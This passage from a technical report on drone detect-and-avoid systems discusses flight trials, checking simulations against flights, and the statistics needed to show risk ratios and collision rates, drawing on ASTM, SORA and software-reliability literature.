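Traffic services for drones could create another dependence. If a service reroutes drones around every aircraft it has data on, most remaining encounters will be with aircraft missing from its data, or will begin after a drone has already started to turn. Weinert and colleagues treated encounters as independent because no such service was operating when they wrote, and they recommended checking that assumption as data became available.

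## Checking the simulation with flight trials

A simulated risk ratio (RR) depends on models, such as the statistical model of the detector in Callari and colleagues' study, and can be wrong if those models are wrong. Stroeve notes that validation studies of collision avoidance have relied heavily on fast simulation and have considered sensor errors and differences between pilots only to a limited extent. Flight trials show whether the real sensor, detector and drone behave as the models assume.

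### What a trial can measure

A trial measures how far away the detector finds real aircraft and how accurately the drone tracks them. It also shows whether the parts work together and supplies data for checking the simulation. It can't measure the collision rate. Even if a drone had one collision per 10,000 flight hours, a thousand times SORA's limit for uncontrolled airspace, a 15-hour trial would almost certainly have none. The share of test encounters that end badly doesn't give the RR either, because the test team chooses those encounters instead of drawing them from real traffic.

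According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X version for large crewed aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. They used the data to update and validate their simulation tools, learned what pilots thought of the alerts, and found several performance problems to fix. Such tests are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements, because cost and safety limit them to a few encounters in which the aircraft can always stay apart.

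A later evaluation tested ACAS Xa on ordinary, unscripted flights across the United States for nine months. It led to changes in the tracking software and in the logic for traffic alerts, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft, so the scripted encounters had evidently not revealed everything that needed changing.

### The procedure in ASTM F3705-25

ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), also known as F3705-25, describes how to test a small drone's system against the F3442 performance standard. Its public summary sets out these steps:

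1. **Test the components.** The developer tests surveillance, alerting, guidance and any operator response separately, in hardware and software.
2. **Fly the system.** Several flight tests may be necessary to collect data for the models.
3. **Validate the models.** The developer checks that the models used in simulation accurately represent the flight results.
4. **Calculate the ratios.** With validated models, the developer estimates the RR and the loss-of-well-clear ratio (LR) from numerous simulations and flight tests.
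5. **Report the results.** The guide provides a standard structure and short example reports.

ISO (2024) lists similar test items in its technical report ISO/TR 23267: modelling and simulation, equipment tests and flight tests.

The ratios come mainly from simulation because, as *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* explains, flight tests are expensive and flying collision intercepts safely takes expertise. The paper calls for manufacturers to supply models of detection probability for each distance and type of target, since an integrator cannot calculate a risk ratio without them.

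ASTM's public summary of its guide doesn't specify how many encounters to fly or how closely the models must match the flights. The developer should agree on both with the aviation authority before the trial, when neither side knows which answer would favour the system. The guide doesn't cover monitoring of systems already in service or encounters between drones.

### The Canadian trials of 2022 and 2023

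*Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (Ellis and Jennings, 2024) describes one of the most detailed public trials. The National Research Council Canada mounted a camera system and two radars on a Bell 205 helicopter that stood in for a drone. A smaller helicopter and a Harvard, a single-engine training aeroplane, flew 80 intercepts against it in 14.7 flight hours. A display guided the intruder's pilot to a chosen conflict point, and navigation systems on both aircraft recorded their true positions.

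Because all the sensors were on one aircraft, they were tested against the same intruders in the same conditions. The table gives the results for the camera system (Iris Automation's Casia X) and one of the radars (Echodyne's EchoFlight).

| | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts analysed | 77 | 49 |
| Missed, all intercepts | 22 | 10 |
| Missed, intruder above the horizon | 2 of 59 | 9 of 35 |
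| Missed, intruder below the horizon | 18 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
| False detections | 0 | 2,812 |
| Average distance at first detection | 1,103 m | 1,990 m |
| Average time left at first detection | 22 s | 43 s |

The published breakdowns don't quite add up. Two of the camera's misses and six of the radar's intercepts appear in neither horizon row.

The camera found nearly every intruder that appeared against the sky and none that appeared against the ground, so an average over all intercepts would depend mostly on how many of each kind the team flew. Ellis and Jennings suggest that the manufacturer had tuned the system to avoid false detections, even though this made it worse at finding aircraft below the horizon.

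The good result above the horizon also has to be judged by detection distance. The standard deviation of the first-detection distance was 456 m. If the distances followed a bell curve, which Ellis and Jennings warn they may not, about a fifth of the detections came when the intruder was already closer than 750 m. The camera would then have found only about 75% of above-horizon intruders by 750 m, less than the 84% required in the earlier example.

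The absence of false detections is also weak evidence that the system rarely produces them. Even if the camera ran for all 14.7 hours, a system that averaged one false detection every five hours would have about a 5% chance of producing none. In the earlier example, ASTM's rule of thumb allowed only about one every 1,000 hours.

The radar's 2,812 false detections came partly from its settings. Echodyne said that the team had pointed the radar's field of view too far down and had not used a feature that removes ground reflections. The team had accepted more false detections to avoid losing real ones, and afterwards removed the false ones using the intruder's recorded position, which a drone in service would not have. To claim the radar's detection rate, a developer would have to measure it again with settings that also keep false detections acceptably low.

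The same trade-off exists for cameras. The system in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) reported an aircraft only after it had appeared in a set number of successive frames. Requiring 16 frames gave 48 false alarms an hour, while requiring 31 gave none and an average detection distance of 1,560 m. The researchers chose 31 because it was the smallest number that gave no false alarms on those recordings, so a new flight could well produce some. For aircraft above the horizon, *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts* (James, Ford and Molloy, 2019) reports an average detection distance of 2,445 m with no false alarms, using recordings of a Cessna 172 on a near-collision course with a drone.

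The Canadian trial also exposed faults that component tests would probably have missed. A typing error in the radar's settings stopped it from tracking anything below a certain angle, and the team had to discard three days of radar data. The second radar, Fortem's R20i, kept losing its data connection and supplied data for only 45 test points. Fortem asked the team not to publish the R20i's detailed results, so the public record lacks those results for the sensor that had the most trouble.

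### How to compare flown and simulated results

Marcus (2022), in *Final Report for DAA Sensor Model Validation Flight Test*, describes how the drone manufacturer General Atomics checked its sensor models for the FAA. A large drone and a light aeroplane flew 20 encounters over two days. For each sensor, engineers converted the measurements and the GPS positions to the same units and reference frame, aligned them in time, and subtracted one from the other to find the sensor's errors. They then compared these errors with those the model would generate.

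Time alignment needs particular care. If two aircraft close at 80 m/s and the sensor's clock is off by half a second, its distance measurements will appear to be wrong by 40 m. Marcus suspected that a timing correction of this kind was the cause when one sensor's distance errors were larger than modelled.

The drone also received ADS-B signals less often than the model assumed, and its altitude errors had a standard deviation of 82 ft instead of the assumed 65 ft. An altimeter that reads 80 ft high at the start of an encounter will probably still do so at the end, so the trial's many altitude readings amount to fewer independent errors. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time if there were 20 independent errors, and about 17% of the time if there were only five.

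Bagnall and colleagues built their sensor model from flight data. They first flew drones to measure how often one received another's Remote ID broadcast at different distances, then used the model to simulate risk ratios. They tested the complete system in a separate six-day trial. The probability of reception depended on the receiving drone's own radio equipment, which could interfere with its receiver. A bench test of the receiver alone could have missed that effect.

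A developer who adjusts a model to fit some flights needs other flights to validate it. Four comparisons cover most of the chain from detection to manoeuvre:

- **Detection probability:** the share of approaches in which the detector has found the intruder by each distance.
- **Track error:** the difference between the reported and true position and velocity, including how long each error persists.
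- **Alert time:** the time left before closest approach when the system raises the alert.
- **Miss distance:** the separation at closest approach, which also tests the model of the drone's manoeuvre.

To check alert time and miss distance, the developer can simulate each flown encounter a thousand times, using the recorded flight paths up to the alert. About 90% of the flown results should fall within the middle 90% of the simulated results for that encounter. In 20 encounters, two results outside their ranges would be normal, but six or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the model were right.

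### How much a small trial can miss

Suppose a developer flies 20 approaches to check a model of a camera detector. The table compares the model's predictions with invented flight results. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with the flights.

| Distance | Model: detected by then | Flights: detected by then | 95% confidence interval |
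|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 m | 35% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12–54% |
| 1,000 m | 65% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36–81% |
| 750 m | 90% | 17 of 20 (85%) | 62–97% |
| 500 m | 98% | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75–99.9% |

Every prediction falls inside its interval, and the two curves would look close on a graph, but the true detection rate at 750 m could be as low as 62%. Under the earlier approximation, if 95% of intruders are in view, 90% of manoeuvres succeed and there are two induced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 100 original ones, a detection rate of 90% gives an RR of 0.25 and a rate of 62% gives 0.49. The flight results are therefore consistent with both a system that comfortably meets ASTM's limit of 0.30 and one that far exceeds it.

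The developer might reject the model only if it had less than a 5% chance of producing as few detections as the trials did. In this example, the developer would reject it after 15 or fewer detections at 750 m. A detector that really finds 75% of intruders, which gives an RR of 0.38, would still pass this check about 41% of the time.

Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, and this result becomes more likely with fewer flights. It is better to decide beforehand the lowest detection rate at which the system would still meet its RR limit, here 84%, and to require the whole confidence interval to lie above that rate. The 20 flights in the table would not meet this requirement.

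### A learned camera detector in both settings

In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) tested the same learned system in simulation and in flight. A drone used cameras and a neural network to find other drones, and changed speed or heading to avoid them. For the simulation, the team built a digital copy of the test site, rendered camera images in ten combinations of weather and light, and sent them to the same type of computer the drone carried.

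The table gives the number of runs in which the aircraft came closer than a preset distance in head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters. Without avoidance, they did so in every run.

| Intruder | Too close in simulation | Too close in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 0 of 6 |
| Below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

There were too few flights to support Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that the simulation closely matches the flights and gives a conservative estimate of real performance. If the simulated rates were exactly right, six flights above the horizon would include no failures about 53% of the time, and six below it would include four or fewer failures about 9% of the time. Zero failures in six flights is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%, nearly four times the simulated rate.

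The flown encounters were also easier than the simulated ones. Without avoidance, the drones passed about 44 m apart on average in flight and about 30 m in simulation, so the system had less separation to add in flight. Using the same encounters in both would have removed this difference.

The comparison is more convincing about the system's main weakness, which is detecting intruders below the horizon. The simulation predicted that the detector would do much worse there, and it did in the flights. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the network losing track of the intruder when the background changes quickly. A different camera system had the same weakness in the Canadian trials, where the intruders were crewed aircraft.

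### What scripted flights leave out

Test pilots don't fly true collision courses against a crewed aircraft. In the Canadian trials, the two aircraft usually began level intercepts 50 to 250 ft apart in altitude, and the intruder passed over or under the helicopter. Iris Automation also separated the aircraft by altitude and tested head-on encounters only in simulation, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Flight testing autonomous detect and avoid technology for drones*. ASSURE's *A18 Final Report* (2021) describes methods for level encounters and for those in which one aircraft climbs or descends towards the other.

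The offset can change how hard the intruder is to detect. An aeroplane that will pass 150 ft (46 m) overhead at 80 m/s moves across the image at about 0.4° per second when it is 750 m away. On a true collision course it would hardly move, so a detector that relies on movement will do better in the trial than in a real emergency. An intruder that flies higher appears against the sky and one that flies lower may appear against the ground, so a developer should fly both and report the results separately.

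Scripted flights also lack surprise, because the intruder's pilot knows where the drone is and follows a plan. The drone never meets a pilot who turns suddenly after only just seeing it. If a remote pilot takes part, the test team can at least avoid telling them what encounters to expect. NASA did this in its Flight Test 6 and compared the remote pilots' responses with those in earlier simulator studies.

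Safety rules exclude the difficult weather and light in which a camera is most likely to fail. The Canadian team required visibility of at least 10 nautical miles (19 km) and clouds at least 2,000 ft above the test altitude. The pilots also had to see each other before they were within one nautical mile, so the team flew no intercepts with a low sun behind the intruder.

The results apply most directly to the aircraft that the team hired, and they provide little evidence about balloons or ultralights. The Canadian radar first detected the aeroplane at 2,705 m on average and the helicopter at 1,684 m. The camera detected both at similar distances, but it overestimated the distance to the helicopter by 180 m on average, compared with 35 m for the aeroplane. Ellis and Jennings suspect that it sometimes misclassified the helicopter as an aeroplane.

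### Recorded data and synthetic images

Replay feeds recorded sensor data through the detection software again. The images contain real haze, vibration and clutter, and a developer can use the same flight to test every new version. After the Canadian trials, Iris Automation said a later version of its software was much better at finding aircraft below the horizon. Replaying the 18 missed approaches would test that claim directly, provided the raw images still exist and nobody used them to train or tune the new version.

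Before the flights, a test team has to decide what data to record for later replay. In the Canadian trials, the team recorded the EchoFlight radar's finished tracks but not its raw detections, to reduce storage and analysis, so nobody can use those recordings to find out how a different tracker would have performed.

Before replay counts as evidence, the developer should run the original software on the recordings and show that it reproduces the detections made in flight, at the same times. The results may differ if, for example, a desktop computer processes frames that the drone's own computer dropped. Replay is also valid only until the drone would have manoeuvred, because after that the recorded images no longer show what its camera would have seen.

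Synthetic images avoid that limit, because a simulator can render the view from wherever the drone goes. They can also show true collision courses, low sun and aircraft the developer could not hire. But a neural network may respond differently to a rendered aeroplane than to a real one, even if the two look alike to a person. The rendered one might have sharper edges, or stand out more clearly against simplified trees.

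The developer should therefore render encounters that the team has already flown, with the same positions, weather and time of day, and run the detector on both the real and the rendered images. Detection distances have to match for each background and type of aircraft, because errors can cancel out in an overall average. For example, the detector could find aircraft at 900 m on average in both sets of images, but 150 m farther away in the rendered images when the background is ground and 150 m closer when it is sky. False detections have to match too. If the developer trained the detector on images from the same simulator, the detector may have learned to recognise that simulator's aircraft, so good results on more synthetic images would prove little.

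The developer needs some real images of fog and glare, because a match between simulated and real images in clear weather doesn't validate how the simulator renders those conditions. Collecting these images doesn't necessarily require a dangerous flight. A drone can record a low sun with no other aircraft nearby, or a camera on the ground can film ordinary air traffic passing in front of the sun. Real collision-course images, such as those in *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*, can help check whether rendered aircraft look right when they hardly move in the image. Without any real images of a condition, the developer can use simulation to find possible failures but not to support a claimed detection rate.

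## Working out how much evidence is enough

Once flight trials support a simulation, the developer still has to decide how many encounters or flight hours are enough, which depends mainly on the kind of target. Showing that the collision rate is below one per 10 million flight hours takes tens of millions of hours, but as few as nine encounters can show that the risk ratio (RR) is below 0.30, if they are a fair sample of those the drone will meet.

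### Hours needed to show a collision rate

Suppose collisions happen at random, at a constant rate per flight hour. The chance of having none in T hours is then e^(−rate × T). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

upper limit = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

Showing that the collision rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, SORA's target for uncontrolled airspace, takes 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷, or 30 million, flight hours without a collision. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that contains the same figure. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying ten hours a day, would need just over eight years to fly that many hours. One collision in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, and two to about 63 million. The stricter target for controlled airspace,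 10⁻⁹, would take 3 billion hours without a collision.

Today's fleets fall far short of this. If each of Zipline's 2.5 million deliveries took half an hour and none ended in a collision with another aircraft, the upper limit on the collision rate would be 2.4 per million hours, 24 times the target.

Counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions shortens the test. If one NMAC in ten is a collision, 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour corresponds to 10⁻⁶ NMACs per hour, so 3 million hours without an NMAC would be enough. If only one in 1,000 is a collision, the upper estimate for a drone and a crewed aircraft, 30,000 hours would be enough. But the developer then relies on a probability of collision given an NMAC that was not measured during the flights and that the drone's own manoeuvres can change.

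### Encounters needed to show a risk ratio

For a risk ratio, the developer takes encounters that would end in an NMAC without the system. In each one, the system either prevents the NMAC or fails to. If it prevents all n of them, the 95% upper limit on the RR follows from:

(1 − RR)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − RR)

| Limit on the RR | Where it applies | Encounters needed with no NMAC |
|---|---|---|
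| 0.66 | SORA, ARC-b | 3 |
| 0.33 | SORA, ARC-c | 8 |
| 0.30 | ASTM 2023, intruder does not transmit | 9 |
| 0.18 | ASTM 2023, intruder transmits | 16 |
| 0.10 | SORA, ARC-d | 29 |

These are the smallest possible tests, and a good system will often fail them. A system with a true RR of 0.15 has a 23% chance of getting through nine encounters without an NMAC, and only a 7% chance of getting through 16. A fairer test uses more encounters and allows some NMACs. If L is the limit and R is the true RR, the number that gives the system an 80% chance of passing is approximately:

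n = [1.645 × √(L × (1 − L)) + 0.842 × √(R × (1 − R))]² ÷ (L − R)²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing. With a limit of 0.18 and a true RR of 0.15, n is (0.632 + 0.301)² ÷ 0.03², or roughly 970. The system passes if at most 154 of the 970 encounters end in an NMAC.

| True RR | Encounters to show it is below 0.30 | Encounters to show it is below 0.18 |
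|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 120 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 970 |
| 0.20 | 120 | Above the limit |
| 0.25 | 500 | Above the limit |

The number of test encounters needed depends mostly on how far the system's risk ratio (RR) is below the limit. A developer who lowers the RR from 0.15 to 0.10 can show compliance with a limit of 0.18 using about an eighth as many encounters.

Developers can estimate a risk ratio quickly only because they can create the encounters. In the earlier example with 5 unmitigated NMACs per million flight hours, waiting for nine chance encounters that would become NMACs without mitigation would take 1.8 million hours, and waiting for 970 would take 194 million. The operator would also have to work out which encounters to count. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*,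 describe the same difficulty with cars. If a car brakes and nothing happens, analysts must reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether it needed to brake.

These calculations also leave out induced NMACs, which the system causes in encounters that would otherwise have ended harmlessly. Suppose one encounter in ten would be an NMAC without the system, and the developer wants to show fewer than two induced NMACs for every 100 original ones. There are 900 harmless encounters for every 100 original NMACs, so the developer has to show a rate below two in 900. That takes about 1,350 harmless encounters with no induced NMAC. This part of the test can therefore require many more encounters than the nine that attract attention.

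### Why a fair sample is the hard part

The 95% confidence applies only to the mix of encounters in the test. Suppose a system has an RR of 0.05 against aeroplanes and 0.60 against ultralights. At a site where aeroplanes and ultralights each account for half of the dangerous encounters, its RR is 0.325, which exceeds ASTM's limit of 0.30. The system would pass a test of nine encounters drawn from that mix about 3% of the time, but it would pass 63% of the time if all nine intruders were aeroplanes. Testing against more aeroplanes would not reveal the problem. Encounter models have their largest gaps among the low, slow aircraft that delivery drones meet.

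The developer can instead require the system to pass separately in each combination of conditions. Five types of intruder, four backgrounds and three kinds of light make 60 combinations, so nine encounters in each make 540. Even a system with an RR of 0.01 in every combination would have less than a 1% chance of completing all 540 without an NMAC. If the test allows some NMACs, a system with an RR of 0.15 in every combination needs about 150 encounters per combination, or 9,000 in all, to have a good chance of passing all 60.

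*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares spreading test cases equally with drawing them at random at the rates they occur in service, and shows that either can be better at finding faults. Suppose a detector fails in only one of the 60 combinations. If that combination accounts for 0.1% of real encounters, a random sample of 540 will probably miss it, while an equal split includes it nine times. If it accounts for 20%, the random sample includes it about 108 times. To get an overall RR from an equal split, the developer must weight each result by how common the combination is among dangerous encounters, which is largely unknown at low altitude.

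Tuning also makes a sample unfair, as reusing a test set does for a detector. A developer who tries 20 versions with a true RR of exactly 0.30, each on nine new encounters, has a 56% chance of seeing at least one pass. Tuning is still a normal part of development. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between evaluating the logic in simulation and changing it. The final test therefore needs encounters that nobody has used for tuning. A new set is easy to generate in a simulator but requires another trial in flight.

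Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a developer simulates 20 intruder paths 50 times each, with different random sensor errors. The 1,000 results are not independent, because a path that is difficult once will usually be difficult again. A standard correction is:

effective number = total runs ÷ [1 + (runs per path − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same path, the 1,000 runs give about as much evidence as 39 independent ones. ASSURE's risk ratios for human pilots appear to come from 32 encounters run ten times each. At the same correlation, those 320 runs would be equivalent to about 58 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the chance of failure to depend on whether the previous run failed. It finds that, in some cases, a record with no failures gives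 less confidence than one with a few. One possible reason is that an unbroken series of successes may mean the runs were nearly identical.

### Sampling error and model error

Every run also shares the simulator's own errors. If the detector model finds aircraft too easily, it does so in all 1,000 runs, and in a million. Zhao and colleagues separate the effects by splitting the difference between a simulated and a real failure rate into three parts:

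difference = sampling error in the simulation + bias of the simulator + sampling error in the real trials

More simulation reduces only the sampling error in the simulated estimate. In one illustration, a self-driving car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The goal is 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to only 91%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real ones.

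Zhao and colleagues then suppose that engineers improve the simulator until it passes, and run 50,000 scenarios. These runs put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%, but by the same method, the 500 real scenarios are compatible with a real-world rate anywhere from 1.8% to 5.0%. They accept that matching a small real sample does not prove a simulator accurate, and that the developer also needs evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

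The same separation works for a drone. Suppose flight trials show that a detector finds 90% of intruders by the 750 m deadline, and the developer puts that figure into the simulator. With the other shares used earlier (95% of intruders in view, 90% of manoeuvres successful, two induced NMACs per 100 original ones), the RR is 0.25. An error of one percentage point in the detection rate changes the RR by 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855 percentage points. The 95% margins are therefore:

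sampling margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ number of simulated encounters)

model margin = 1.96 × 0.855 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ number of flown approaches)

total margin = √(sampling margin² + model margin²)

| Flown approaches | Simulated encounters | Sampling margin | Model margin | Total margin | Highest plausible RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.116 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.36 |
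| 200 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.29 |

Running a thousand times as many simulated encounters hardly changes the conclusion, while making ten times as many flights brings the highest plausible risk ratio (RR) below 0.30. A developer with 20 flights and a million simulated encounters should therefore spend any remaining money on more flights.

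The model margin in the table covers only the uncertainty from having few flights. It doesn't cover bias, which could come from a simulator that treats missed detections in successive frames as independent, or from flights that all took place in clear weather. If the true RR were 0.35 but bias lowered the estimate to 0.25, a million simulated encounters would still give 0.25, plus or minus 0.001.

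This kind of error has become more important. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing possible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the method for judging each result can be trusted.

### The argument that testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody can show a very low failure rate by testing alone. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

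One short cut that Butler and Finelli examine is to remove faults as tests reveal them and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to the faults in an experimental program and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 of them to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain rarely appear in tests.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But an experiment with 27 versions of one program found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Measuring the rate of joint failures would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

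*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as results arrive. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for T hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another T hours without failure. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer must therefore first see it run for a billion hours without failure.

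A good development process also provides some evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Adding such evidence to a clean test record raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

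### How far the argument applies to detect-and-avoid

SORA's collision target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is at the edge of the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. An RR of 0.30 is much easier to show, because it lets the system fail in three out of ten dangerous encounters. Even the lowest safety level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one failure in ten demands. The low collision rate comes mostly from the rarity of other aircraft. In the earlier example, 5 unmitigated NMACs per million hours, an RR of 0.2 and one collision in ten NMACs multiply to 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, although the system reduces the risk only fivefold.

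Butler and Finelli show that rarely used systems take less time to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their requirement takes 1.14 million years of testing for software that acts ten times a second, but only 16 days for software that acts once a month. They dismiss the monthly case as irrelevant to flight control, which has to act continuously. An avoidance system that meets a dangerous intruder once in 200,000 hours is much closer to the monthly case.

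Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a system's surroundings so that its software needs only modest reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines, which rule out assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Setting a modest risk ratio (RR) target for detect-and-avoid, and relying on route planning to keep encounters rare, follows the same approach.

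However, multiplying the encounter rate by the RR is valid only if the RR was measured on the encounters that remain after planning. In the earlier fleet example, where route planning raised the RR from 0.2 to 0.6, a developer who kept the old RR would predict 4 NMACs instead of 12. Keeping the old RR is the same mistake as assuming that redundant programs fail independently, because the encounters that one layer fails to prevent may also be the hardest for the next.

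The argument also applies in full to any error the system can make at any moment. A detector that examines ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, nearly all of them about empty sky. If a false detection could make the drone dive into a building, and the limit for that event is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the detector could cause it at most once in 360 billion frames. Showing this by testing would again take 30 million hours. Limiting the harm is more practical, for example by confining every manoeuvre to a tube that is clear of obstacles, as Amazon does.

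ASTM's limits on equipment failures lie between these extremes. Showing fewer than one loss of function in 100 flight hours takes about 300 hours without a failure. Showing that a system meets the strictest limit, one hazardously misleading output in 10,000 hours, takes about 30,000 hours without one. Several dozen units on a test bench could complete those hours in a month or two, but the test would cover only hardware faults, not aircraft that the detector misses while working normally.

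### Adding earlier evidence with conservative Bayesian inference

The formulas so far leave out everything the developer knew before the test, such as how earlier versions performed. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible value of the RR. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and when there are few failures, the result depends heavily on what they assume.

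Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues' *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states only a confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p. The method then finds, among all the distributions that fit this statement, the one that gives the least confidence in the limit after the test. If n encounters produce no failure, that lowest confidence is:

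confidence = θ × (1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ × (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula is based on the worst case. It treats a system that meets its goal as only just meeting it, and a system that misses its goal as having a risk ratio just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one.

Suppose a developer designs for an RR of 0.15 and wants to show that it is below 0.30. The developer's three earlier detectors all met this goal, so the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) rule gives a prior confidence of 4/5, or 80%. After nine encounters without an NMAC, the two terms are 0.8 × 0.85⁹ = 0.185 and 0.2 × 0.70⁹ = 0.008. The confidence rises to 0.185 ÷ (0.185 + 0.008), or 96%.

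The table gives the test needed for 95% confidence. The last column applies the method to a collision rate, with a goal of 10⁻⁸ per hour and a limit of 10⁻⁷.

| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal | Encounters without an NMAC, to show an RR below 0.30 | Hours without a collision, to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 57 million |
| 50% | 16 | 33 million |
| 80% | 9 | 17 million |
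| 90% | 4 | 8 million |
| Standard formula, no prior | 9 | 30 million |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the test to about a quarter of the hours, but 8 million is still far too many to fly before approval. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, the standard method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident that the car is already 100 times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

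No amount of testing lets the method support a claim better than the goal, so the developer in the example could never use it to show an RR below 0.15. Failures also greatly increase the testing needed. With one fatality on record, the method takes 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 4 fatalities per billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

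Retraining a network may make it worse. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles and the company then changes its software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. With 99% certainty, the new version needs another 19 million miles. With 80% certainty, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did. Testing an update as a new system may therefore take fewer miles if the assessor has only moderate confidence in it.

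### Objections and the problem of combining evidence

Daniels and Tudor reject most statistical claims about software. Many reliability models assume that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs, but programs store information that can change their behaviour. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then predictably fails on 29 February 2020. They also object that running a million copies for an hour each is little evidence of how one copy will behave on its second day.

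This objection is stronger against counts of flight hours than against risk ratios. An encounter test doesn't depend on the software behaving randomly, because the encounters are drawn at random. The leap-year problem remains if the draw omits a condition such as snow. Tests of a tracker that stores information during a flight should also include some simulated encounters several hours after take-off.

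Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, distinguish a "statistical" position, which requires failure rates inferred from realistic tests or operation, from a "perfectionist" one, which looks for evidence that the software has no faults. The perfectionist position is hard to defend for a learned detector, which will inevitably miss some aircraft. The useful evidence is a statistical estimate of how many it will miss.

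A more serious difficulty for conservative Bayesian inference is justifying the prior confidence. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, warns that following it does not establish a failure rate for the software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability its recommended practices achieve. Learning assurance is newer, so there is even less of a record of how often detectors developed that way meet their goals. The 80% in the example depends on treating three earlier detectors as similar to the new one, which is doubtful if the new one has a different camera or network.

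An assessor needs to calculate the method's worst case separately for each claim, because the distribution that gives the least confidence in a limit is not the one that gives the highest average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who calculates the worst case for one of these measures and reuses it for the other will underestimate the risk.

Even a correct statement of confidence leaves some doubt, and that doubt adds risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, convert an expert's confidence in a strong claim into a weaker claim that holds without that doubt. If a regulator is 95% confident that the RR is at most 0.30, the worst case is that the system prevents nothing in the other 5%. The chance that the next dangerous encounter ends in an NMAC is then at most 0.95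 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.335. This correction is small for a risk ratio, but it can decide whether a collision rate meets its target. If a regulator is 99% confident that the rate meets a target of 10⁻⁷, but thinks it could otherwise be 10⁻⁵, the average rate could be almost twice the target.

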